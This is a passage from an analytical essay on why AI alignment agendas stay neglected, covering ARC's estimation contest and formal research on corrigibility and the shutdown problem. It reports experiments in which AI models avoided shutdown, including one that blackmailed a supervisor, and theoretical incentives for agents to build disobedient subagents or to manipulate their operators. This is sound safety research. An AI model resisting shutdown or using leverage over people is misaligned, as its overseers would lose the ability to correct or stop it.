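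The visitor's account supports this. The visitor had known of ARC since its founding and thought it "unusually theoretical and abstract". ELK made sense to the visitor as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on existing models. Then Winer, whom the visitor had met at a workshop, suggested a visit to Berkeley. During the two-week stay, ARC's staff gave the visitor some small projects suited to a statistical physicist, and the visitor found the problems "astonishingly concrete". The visitor spent much of the day arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard.

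This is one visitor's report, and the hosts had picked the problems and were hiring. The comparison is still useful because the same person, with the same training, could not find a place to start on ELK but was working on ARC's new problems within days. The personal invitation also mattered, because without it the visitor would probably not have learned that the problems had changed.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

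In late May 2026 ARC opened its new problems to the public through the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it ran with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests. Contestants wrote programs that take the weights of a random MLP and estimate each output neuron's average over random inputs. According to AIcrowd, the score was the squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used, or by one half if the fraction was smaller than that. Any method was allowed, including sampling.

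The warm-up networks were 256 neurons wide and 8 layers deep. Phase 1, which opened on 18 June, used networks of the same width with 32 layers, and a compute budget large enough to run each one about 65,000 times. Phase 1 offered $50,000 in prizes and Phase 2 another $100,000, for a total of more than $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Most of the money was for accuracy, but the rest included $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the best algorithmic contribution. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) promised this prize to the method that most improved ARC's understanding. ARC was less interested in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants, careful code optimisation, or indecipherable programs written by language models.

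Newcomers could start easily because the organisers supplied a starter kit and contestants could score a program at once on their own computers. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the security engineer jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the write-ups with the help of a language model. In a separate plain-language account, jamesrahenry reported finishing 133rd of 311 entrants. Most contestants did not explain their methods. One found that 864 of 1,405 graded entries had beaten their own, and almost all of those were undocumented. A prize for the best score gives contestants a reason to keep good ideas to themselves, at least until the contest closes.

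The better Phase 1 entries mostly used some form of sampling. Several teams independently chose the same 66,048 input directions, spread very evenly over a sphere, and one contestant proved that no fixed set of that size with positive weights could do more than about 0.02 per cent better on the measure used. This work is good mathematics, but it concerns where to sample and makes little use of the particular network's weights. Other gains came from skipping neurons that never fire or multiplying matrices faster.

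Some results were closer to what ARC wanted. Cipo's *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks* changed the step in ARC's cumulant method that compresses the information after each layer. According to jamesrahenry's survey, this cut the error by 77 per cent compared with tracking cumulants up to the third order. It also beat fourth-order tracking with about one two-hundredth of the compute. The change improved the theory, but the error was still about eight times that of the best sampling rule on the same networks.

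Another team measured the limit of such improvements by replacing the means and covariances in its estimator with their true values at every layer. Even this program, which could not be built in practice, would have come about fifth. Two teams also found that multiplying the usual formula's answer by roughly 0.992 made it much more accurate. Nobody could derive that number, so explaining it is an open problem that a theorist could start on now.

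jamesrahenry also tested networks of different shapes to find where formulas stop beating sampling. At a width of 64 the crossover came before 24 layers, and at a width of 1,024 it came at 48 layers or later. The Phase 1 networks were almost exactly at the crossover. The result fits ARC's theory, in which width helps and depth hurts, but it also means that a modest change in the contest's settings decides which approach looks better.

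ARC made such a change for Phase 2, using networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) says the aim was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The change seems to have worked, since by September one team that tracked third cumulants and a simplified fourth had an error within about 25% of the leaders'. Submissions closed on 17 October, and one participant gave 15 November as the date for announcing winners, but AIcrowd does not appear to have published a final ranking by early December.

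ARC got a few ideas and a great deal of tuning from the write-ups, which is about as much as one could expect from a contest on a central problem. The hardness explanation would predict that entries on this part of the agenda would all fail on objections ARC already knew, and they did not. It is less clear how much the newcomers themselves contributed, because nearly every late write-up disclosed that language models had run most of the experiments under human direction. The contestant who wrote an 82-page report did not write or edit any code. ARC had encouraged this use of language models to see how far it would go, but it makes the contest a weaker test of whether more people would help.

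### Christiano's return

ARC already had the new problems when its founder, Paul Christiano, came back to run it in 2026, so his reputation cannot explain why visitors found more to do, though it may affect how many come next. *Returning to ARC* announced that ARC was hiring a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of its research, and that a hiring round for researchers would follow within months. Christiano expected the group to grow rapidly.

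Christiano's claim that the safety community undervalues this work rests on his estimate of how other methods will fare. He thinks there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. The approach depends on two assumptions. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that a training process able to produce a behaviour could also produce an explanation of it.

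Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Counting smaller benefits too, he expects its work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. He considers this an exceptional return for such a small group. If the technical bet is wrong, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

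A researcher could accept all of these numbers and still work on something else. In a reply to a commenter on the post, Christiano said that one of the main arguments against a project like ARC is that existing methods may well scale, and a takeover could still happen because developers apply them badly. Someone who took that risk more seriously would work on improving today's methods because of their merits, not because they are fashionable. His claim of undervaluation is therefore mostly a disagreement about probabilities.

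Time is a further difficulty. ARC usually tries people out for ten weeks before hiring them. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. On that forecast, only newcomers who become productive within months are certain to be useful, so the supply of ready problems matters more than it did in 2022.

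### The parts without a starting point

Only some of the agenda has concrete problems to work on. Winer describes several pieces that ARC needs besides its estimators, and they are at very different stages.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the least developed. Nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Winer "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work and suspects that nobody else at ARC can either. Anyone who joined to work on it would lack a concrete problem to start on, as newcomers did in 2023.

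ARC has made more progress on handling real data. A model's inputs come from the world, so facts about them, such as how many people ask a chatbot for help with homework, can't be derived mathematically. ARC would learn such facts from samples while still analysing the model itself mechanistically. Winer says that within a few months this went from a problem ARC did not know how to approach to a series of bounded questions. These questions still require too much background to give to outsiders, though he thinks ARC could separate out parts of them with some work.

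Another question is what behaviour to train for once the tools exist, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda. Working on it takes a good understanding of both ARC's methods and alignment more generally, and few people have both.

The oldest gap concerns structure. ARC believes that if a network's behaviour is far from a heuristic estimate, there must be a reason that someone could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a similar belief the no-coincidence principle. Neyman stated a precise version in 2025 for reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits so that every input gives a different output. In a random circuit on 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 of them should do so. It would be an astonishing coincidence if none did. Neyman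 conjectured that every circuit in which none do has a short explanation that a fast program can check, and that for at least 99 per cent of random circuits no explanation would pass the check.

A conjecture this precise can attract outsiders. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson took it up in a 2025 paper that proposed certain wide random neural networks as another good place to study it. But the principle was still a working belief in June 2026, when Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be some kind of compressed description of the network. It also expects to have to watch the network during training, because a finished network could in principle be too scrambled for anyone to work out how it operates. Winer thinks good toy examples would help a great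 deal, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

### Whether the new problem is an easier one

Most of the problems ARC has solved lack learned structure. The contest used networks with random weights. The half-spaces, logic puzzles and matrices were random too, and Hilton and colleagues point out that none of them has learned parameters. A model that deceives its overseers does so because of something it learned. A random network has learned nothing, so a method could beat sampling on every random architecture and still miss deception in a trained model.

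Hilton compares the plan to a proof by induction. Estimating random networks is part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step is to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which he expects to be much harder. If that step works, the results on random networks are the beginning of a solution; otherwise, they are a separate branch of mathematics that happened to offer good problems. Neyman and colleagues reported some progress on trained two-layer networks, so ARC has at least begun on the harder case.

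ARC also tried to make the principle fully formal, but failed because "mechanistic" was undefined. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes a conjecture that would have avoided this problem. The squared error of sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, so its sum over all *N* grows without limit, though slowly. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, by enough for its errors to have a finite sum. Researchers, or an AI, could then have searched for estimators with a finite sum instead of judging whether each one was mechanistic.

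Hilton and colleagues found such estimators for several problems. As they were about to publish, an internal OpenAI model produced a counterexample to a central version of the conjecture, and ARC verified it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The general conjecture is very likely false too. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to match sampling, and Hilton and colleagues became only slightly less confident in that principle.

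ARC's researchers and visitors had worked on the conjecture for about a person-year, which Hilton and colleagues now call "a strategic mistake, even ex ante". They think they should have predicted that AI would soon be able to settle such a formal question, and they have moved effort toward conceptual work. This complicates the case for concrete problems, because a question precise enough to give a visiting academic is often precise enough to give a model, and newcomers also have trouble starting on the parts that models do badly.

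The restatement made one part of the agenda tractable and gave outsiders a way to start work on it without making it more prestigious, as the entry-point explanation predicts. Whether it brought the original goal closer depends on trained networks, where ARC has also tried to provide a starting point. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. Explaining one, in ARC's sense, means estimating mechanistically how well it performs its task. ARC attributes the lack of work on such models partly to confusion about what counts as an explanation, and does not think the field is close to fully understanding the models.

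## Formal corrigibility: a clear problem with discouraging results

Researchers on formal corrigibility have known since 2015 roughly what would count as an answer. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagined an agent with a shutdown button and a utility function, which is a rule that scores every outcome. Three of the four worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted a utility function that would give the agent five properties:

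1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Apart from this, it pursues its normal goal.

They used the button as a small model of correction in general, and did not expect anyone to fit one to a real machine. One obvious approach is to keep the agent's goal and add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. They rejected it because an agent that still had an incentive to stay on would look for methods the penalties did not cover. They compared the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

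### Utility indifference

As the off-switch example showed, an agent protects itself if shutdown scores too little and seeks shutdown if it scores too much. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making an AI indifferent to whether its operators destroy it. In the 2015 version, the designers add a correction to the shutdown score. For each action the agent might take before anyone presses the button,

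correction = expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does.

Suppose the normal task is worth 10 if nobody presses the button. After a press, shutting down is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 0. The agent estimates a 20 per cent chance of a press. Guarding the button would cut that to 1 per cent, but would also reduce the value of the normal task to 9. Without the correction, the agent guards the button because doing so raises its expected score from 8.2 to 8.92.

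With the correction, leaving the button alone adds 10 − 1 = 9 to the shutdown score, so a press is worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as no press. If the agent guards the button, the correction is 9 − 1 = 8 and both cases are worth 9. Guarding now only loses the agent a point, and so would putting the same effort into making a press more likely. Once someone has pressed the button, the correction is fixed, so the agent shuts down because that is worth 10 and carrying on is worth 9.

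The correction fails when the agent builds other machines. Suppose it writes the software for some construction equipment, and making the equipment obey the button lowers the value of normal work from 10 points to 9.99. The agent values obedient equipment at 9.99 whether or not anyone presses the button. With disobedient equipment, a press would be a disaster scoring −1,000, but the correction rises to 1,010, so the agent still values that case at 10. It therefore builds the disobedient equipment to gain 0.01 points.

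The agent also has an incentive to press its own button after bad luck. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss makes the normal task worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, so watching the coin has an expected value of 5. But if the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected normal score without a press is then 10, and the correction raises the value of a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although this doesn't make heads more likely. If the agent couldn't reach the button, it could commit to doing something destructive after any bad luck, so that its operators would press the button.

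Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might stop the agent from building the arm. The problem with the construction equipment looked harder to fix because it exposes a conflict between the fourth and fifth properties. An agent that should keep its machines obedient and otherwise pursue its normal goal needs to know how much of that goal to give up for obedience. If it should give up any amount, it might spend all its resources checking and rechecking that it can still shut down. They concluded that the problem was wide open.

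### Outsiders at the workshops

This history tests the entry-point explanation well because newcomers could start easily. They needed no computer cluster, and the arithmetic above covers most of the 2015 results. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a plain-language introduction, describes those results as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility.

MIRI also tried to recruit outsiders. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI's resistance to changes in its goals seemed relatively easy to explain to other researchers. MIRI ran workshops with various mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but "nobody came up with a really good idea". One reader took this sentence as a challenge, had a promising idea within minutes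 and posted it. The idea was very similar to utility indifference.

The hardness explanation predicts this pattern of outsiders starting easily and getting stuck where the veterans did, but a few workshops are a small effort. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that the world has put far less work into corrigibility than into string theory. It also blames the way the work was received, saying that grantmakers and journal editors had trouble seeing what the problem was, and that many people who saw the simple puzzles concluded that MIRI expected real AI to be simple and mathematical. A newcomer could therefore do good work and have nowhere to publish it, which gives the fashion explanation some support.

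Yudkowsky and Soares came to believe that corrigibility is unnatural for a capable agent. An agent is less likely to achieve almost any goal if it lets someone replace that goal, so agents that plan well tend to resist. A 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of Google DeepMind supports a similar conclusion. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data, and described new situations in which avoiding shutdown serves most of those goals.

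The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that assumption. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) also points out that an agent can have several goals. If one of them is to respect people's wishes, staying on against their wishes might serve its goals poorly overall. Whether corrigibility is unnatural therefore depends on what training produces, which the mathematics of utility functions cannot settle.

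### Why MIRI withdrew

MIRI had begun to reduce its alignment research in late 2020. Soares wrote that December that an engineering-heavy programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because its hope that anybody would find a technical solution in time had declined and the public and policymakers had responded better than expected to warnings about extinction. Soares and Yudkowsky had gone further, and thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They preferred to enhance human minds first and leave the problem to the enhanced humans.

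The agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June. According to a MIRI newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results soon enough. Lack of money was not the cause, since MIRI (2024) expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. In the same end-of-year update, MIRI wrote that alignment research there and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly".

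Corrigibility was only one of the team's subjects, but the decision is still evidence about it because two of the people who had posed the problem made that decision. They left because they no longer believed in the approach, as the hardness explanation predicts. However, they thought the work was too hard for the time available, so someone who expected superintelligence in forty years could agree with them about the difficulty and still hire theorists.

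One person at MIRI added a dissent to the January announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. The team's members also wanted to continue. In August, abramdemski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* having been out of work for a little over a month without yet securing a grant. So in 2024 some experienced theorists who wanted to do this kind of work had problems to work on but lacked paid jobs.

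### A contest and a fellowship

Contests were also bringing in new people. AI Alignment Awards ran two, one on the shutdown problem and one on AI systems that learn unintended goals. Entrants did not need experience in AI safety. The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000, though they expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a $75,000 grant for the shutdown contest.

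The two contests drew 118 entries in total, compared with ARC's 197 for ELK. In 2023, AI Alignment Awards gave four main prizes totaling $39,000 for the shutdown problem. The largest, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for an impossibility result, and two entries won $6,000 each. In one, Elliot Nelson suggested that an agent might accept shutdown if it expected people to correct its beliefs and restart it. In the other, Ethan Perez and three colleagues presented a method for automatically writing tests of language models. They found that training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown.

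Snyder's result is short enough to show in full. Suppose we want an agent to follow two rules. If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, it should choose the one with the higher expected score. And if one action scores better than another both when shutdown happens and when it does not, it should choose that one, whatever the action does to the chance of shutdown. The second rule stops it from paying to influence shutdown. These four actions (the numbers are only an illustration) make the two rules conflict:

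| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| C | 10% | 4 | 9 | 8.5 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The agent must prefer A to B because A has the same chance of shutdown and a higher expected score. It must prefer B to C because B scores better in both cases. By the same reasoning, it must prefer C to D and D to A, so its preferences are circular. Any solution must therefore break one of the rules. An agent using utility indifference breaks the expected-score rule, since it considers only the score if nobody presses the button and would choose B over A.

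Soares, who judged both Thornley's entry and Snyder's, thought the result would be useful for analysing proposals because "impossibility results have a history of revealing paths forwards". A newcomer to the problem had produced something that one of its founders counted as progress. That meets the definition of an entry point more clearly than most of the ELK entries did, even though the result was negative.

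Philosophers could also be paid for this work. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety ran a seven-month fellowship that brought philosophers to San Francisco to study risks from AI. Thornley took part, as did Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, who later published a different answer to the shutdown problem.

### Incomplete preferences

Thornley proved that the problem remains hard for a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers. He then looked for an assumption of the theorems that designers could drop, and chose completeness. An agent with complete preferences can be exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, but adding a single coin to the long life makes the agent prefer it, which gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. An agent with incomplete preferences can still lack a preference after the coin is added. Similarly, a person may have no preference between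 pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after someone adds chocolate chips to the mint, despite liking mint better with the chips.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposed training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent prefers four coins to two if both lives last five steps. It chooses at random between a life of two steps and one of five, even if the longer one offers a thousand coins. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, the agent will never give up anything of value to change how long it is likely to run.

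To train this behaviour, *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) put simple agents in small grid worlds where they collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. Each agent played the same world many times without remembering its earlier choices, and received less reward whenever it repeated an earlier run length. It did best by picking a length at random and then collecting as many coins as it could in that time. Thornley's restatement gave others something to work on. His co-authors included people at Imperial College London, Brown University and New College of Florida, and an independent researcher.

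A later group, Cullen and colleagues (2026), applied the method to language models in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, then tested them on a new kind of choice, in which the model could give up some of its score to make an early shutdown less likely. For example, doing nothing might give equal chances of a short run scoring 2 and a long run scoring 10, an average of 6. Accepting the trade might lower those scores to 1 and 9 but make the long run 90 per cent likely, for an average of 8.2. A model that maximises its average score accepts the trade, while one that has no preference about how long it runs declines.

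Training lowered the average probability of accepting a lower score to influence shutdown from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. For both models, the share of prompts on which this was the most likely choice fell from more than half to under 1 per cent. But the Llama model overgeneralised and tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so improved the score at every length. The models were also choosing among labelled options with the scores written out, which is very different from an agent discovering for itself that it could disable a monitor.

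Thorstad's main objection is that indifference to how long they run makes agents less useful. If pressing a button gives an agent three more steps in which to do good work, pressing it is often the right choice, but Thornley's agent presses it only half the time. The loss can be as large as the value of the extra steps. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this loss but regard it as necessary, because an agent that prefers longer runs is liable to resist shutdown.

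Subagents remain a difficulty here too. One of the researchers conceded to a reader that incomplete preferences alone do not stop an agent from building others that resist shutdown. The researcher argued that an agent's easiest way to make another agent is to copy itself, and the copy would be equally indifferent. The agent would also not give anything up to keep such a project secret, so people would probably notice it. These are plausible reasons to expect good behaviour in practice, but they do not guarantee the fourth property from 2015.

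### Uncertainty about what people want

Another approach is to make the agent unsure of its own goal. In the off-switch game, published by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues in 2017, a robot tries to do what its user wants without knowing exactly what that is. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting a well-informed user decide is worth 6 on average, because the user allows the action only if it is good. The robot keeps the switch working because the user's decision is useful information.

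With these payoffs, the robot defers only if it thinks the user's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 60 per cent sure will defer to a user who is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time, while one that is 99 per cent sure will override a user who is wrong 2 per cent of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a case that the game's designers had also noticed, in which a robot with another source of the same information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

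In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey found that an error in the robot's model of what people value can make it ignore a shutdown command. This is a serious weakness, since a shutdown button is meant for cases in which the designers got something wrong. Soares and colleagues had given a similar example, in which an AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction learns whether opiates or stimulants work better and resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging them. More recently, the philosopher Sven Neth argued that an agent might not defer even if it is uncertain, because it might not value learning or might not expect to learn people's actual preferences.

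Thorstad is more hopeful about this approach. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent might prefer to continue, but take an urgent request to stop as a sign that continuing would be catastrophic. This reply works for agents that are already roughly aligned. But the formal problem mainly concerns agents whose training has gone wrong, and Thornley's proposal is meant to work even for an agent that cares only about paperclips.

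### What other proposals give up

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) drops the requirement that the agent should not want to shut down. If an agent whose final goal is shutdown escapes human control, it will press its own button instead of taking over the world. Soares and colleagues warned that such an agent might threaten or manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this danger less serious than it sounds.

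In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms of MIRI proposed training an agent whose only goal is corrigibility, so that it obeys the people in charge, avoids large side effects and reports possible problems. The agent would have no other goal to defend. It would cure cancer, for example, only because someone had asked it to. But Harms has no satisfactory mathematical definition of corrigibility, so developers would have to convey the idea through examples, and the agent might learn something close to it that fails under pressure. Harms later published a list of serious flaws in the proposal.

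Several groups have kept the 2015 list of requirements but changed the mathematics. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) described an agent that meets six requirements, including versions of the original ones, under certain conditions. Critics replied that meeting those conditions requires solving the hard part first, since the designers must already be able to identify "someone has pressed the button" inside the agent's model of the world.

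*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can produce all the required properties across a broad class of environments. It proposes ranking several rewards instead, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. An absolute ranking may bring back the problem of an agent that endlessly checks its own off switch, unless designers specify very carefully when a safety reward counts as satisfied.

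*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify an existing goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts changes. An agent that accepts a change receives the reward it predicted it would have earned if it had prevented the change without losing any reward by doing so. The modified goal meets all of the 2015 properties except the one about subagents, which needs an extension. Like most of these results, it describes a good goal but doesn't ensure that training will produce an agent with that goal.

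*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the ideas of Thornley and Russell with utilities in which no amount of one good can outweigh another. Its model makes the strong assumption that preferences about tasks are independent of preferences about shutdown. In practice, whether a machine should stop at once may depend on its current task, for example if it is holding up a wall.

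### Shutdown resistance in real models

Until recently, the usual evidence for the shutdown problem was theoretical. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a broader test on thirteen models. They set each model a series of maths problems and warned it partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. As Thorstad reports, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown and kept solving problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 still avoided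 shutdown in 2 per cent of runs.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found a less alarming explanation. According to an interview excerpt in *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, a model's written reasoning gave finishing the problems as its goal, or suggested that the script might be a puzzle its operator wanted it to investigate. The resistance disappeared when the researchers told three models exactly how to comply, and also when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model.

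These experiments gave theorists evidence to cite for why their problem matters. Thornley cites Schlatter's results as a sign that the worry is no longer purely theoretical, as do Cullen and colleagues. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for turning records of an agent's work into shutdown tests, cites the 2015 paper and Thornley's proposals. The formal papers of 2025 suggest that interest has risen somewhat, though Thornley's contest entry came before the experiments. The experiments may also have drawn people away from theory. A researcher who sees better wording remove the resistance has good reason to write more tests and prompts, and can get a result in an afternoon. But theorists care about whether a model would resist if it had a strong reason to, and a model that stops because its instructions are clear might still do so.

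### Too hard, out of fashion, or adequately staffed

The evidence that corrigibility is too hard is strongest for the full list of five properties from 2015. Eleven years of work have not produced an agent that demonstrably has all five without strong assumptions. The impossibility results explain some of these failures, but they apply only to particular kinds of agent. Thornley used them to find an assumption worth dropping, and within a few years other people were training language models using the resulting approach. Difficulty therefore better explains why Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope than why so few people tried the remaining approaches.

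Formal corrigibility may also have gone out of fashion once chatbots seemed to follow instructions. This probably doesn't explain MIRI's withdrawal, which began about two years before the release of ChatGPT, but it may have deterred newcomers after 2022. A utility function with a shutdown button must have seemed to have little to do with a chatbot that stops when asked, and the most visible jobs involved training and testing such models. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a companion to the Arb inventory, lists 6 agendas that address the unnaturalness of corrigibility and 29 that address goals that generalise badly.

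The newcomers who stayed often had rewards from elsewhere. Thornley published his theorems in *Philosophical Studies* and moved to a post at MIT, so his career did not depend on how AI companies regarded the subject. Academic philosophy provided the journals and posts that MIRI had struggled to secure. This supports the fashion explanation, because capable people made progress once they had a contest, a fellowship and a profession that valued the work. But the evidence comes from only a handful of people, and nobody knows how many others tried and gave up.

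The agenda might also have about the right number of people. If Thorstad is right that ordinary training can make agents respect a clear and urgent request, a few philosophers checking the difficult cases may be enough. The case for more people depends on the chance that this training fails in much more capable systems. Developers would then need to know what kind of agent they were trying to produce, and a theorist can work on that question now with few resources. Even so, an extra theorist would probably contribute more by testing incomplete preferences on stronger agents, or by studying what happens when those agents build other agents, than by looking for another utility function with all five properties.

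## What moves researchers toward neglected questions in other sciences

So few people have worked on the three agendas that a single contest or resignation can change the overall pattern. Other sciences offer larger samples. Biologists can count the papers on each human gene and compare the counts with signs of how much the gene matters. Economists have followed thousands of scientists after new funding or a new tool made a topic more attractive.

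### Why biologists study the same proteins

In *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, brain researchers noted that more than a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature. They asked whether the cause was social or whether these genes had unusual biology, which is close to asking whether an alignment agenda is understaffed because it is unfashionable or because it is intractable.

Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011), in *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, examined whether sequencing the human genome had changed what researchers worked on. One of them, Aled Edwards, and several co-authors presented the argument in *Nature* the same month. They counted the papers on each of the 518 human protein kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on and off. Up to 2002, when a full list of the kinases appeared, 84 per cent of the papers were about just 50 of them. The same 50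 still accounted for 74 per cent in 2009, while the 300 least studied accounted for 5 per cent. An average kinase in the top group therefore got about 90 times as many papers as one in the bottom group.

Importance doesn't seem to explain why some kinases are more popular with researchers than others. Isserlin and colleagues cite experiments that silenced kinases one at a time, in which most of the kinases essential to cells were little studied. Three neglected kinases did become popular within the decade, after geneticists linked them to cancer or Parkinson's disease.

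A second family of proteins, the 48 nuclear receptors, allowed a better test of what attracts researchers. Biologists discovered about 30 of them in the mid-1990s without knowing what most of them did. Drug companies tried to make a chemical probe for every one but succeeded with only some. These probes are molecules that switch a protein on or off so that researchers can see what changes. By 2009, each of the 19 most studied receptors had a good probe for sale, compared with 2 of the other 29. Interest in a receptor tended to rise soon after its probe came out. Probes that worked badly in cells or weren't sold made little difference.

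Isserlin and colleagues admit they cannot separate cause from correlation. A protein that is easy to make a probe for may be easy to study in other ways, and suppliers prefer to stock what sells. Some of the 19 were also well known before the companies began. Still, given the timing, the probes probably had some effect. A link to disease often attracted the first researchers, but whether work continued depended more on the tools. Something similar may have happened with ELK, where prizes attracted people but few found a second problem to work on.

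Neglected proteins rarely get research tools because nobody has shown that the proteins matter, which is hard to do without those tools. Edwards told The Scientist that this was "certainly a circular argument" and that making such tools had little commercial value.

### How an old obstacle becomes a habit

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, measured how well a gene's physical and biological properties predict the attention it gets. They collected 430 features for each of 12,948 genes, including the gene's length, how active it is in different tissues, and how much of its protein a standard laboratory cell line contains. They then trained a model on 90 per cent of the genes and used it to predict the number of papers on each of the rest. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64,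 where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

Using only fifteen of the features gave almost as high a correlation, 0.61. Biologists had already suspected that all fifteen affected how easily a gene could be studied with older methods. An abundant protein, for example, is easier to detect. A few, such as how badly people tolerate mutations in the gene, may also reflect the gene's importance, so the correlation may not be due to convenience alone.

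Importance explains only part of the imbalance in how much attention genes receive. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to have strong genetic evidence of importance to human health, but they received about thirteen times as much attention. The 16 per cent of genes that biologists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015.

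Genes often remained neglected after the original obstacle to studying them had gone. About 27 per cent of genes had never had a full publication, but for 83 per cent of these, large-scale experiments had already produced data that could help in planning a study. One neglected gene, C1orf106, had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, yet nobody followed it up until shortly before 2018.

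The imbalance can outlast its cause. Suppose one gene has 40 papers and another has 10, because the second gene's protein was too scarce for the methods of the 1980s. A new method then makes both equally easy to study. If researchers choose between the genes at random, another 100 papers would bring the totals to about 90 and 60. But if they choose in proportion to each gene's existing papers, the expected totals are 120 and 30, still a ratio of four to one.

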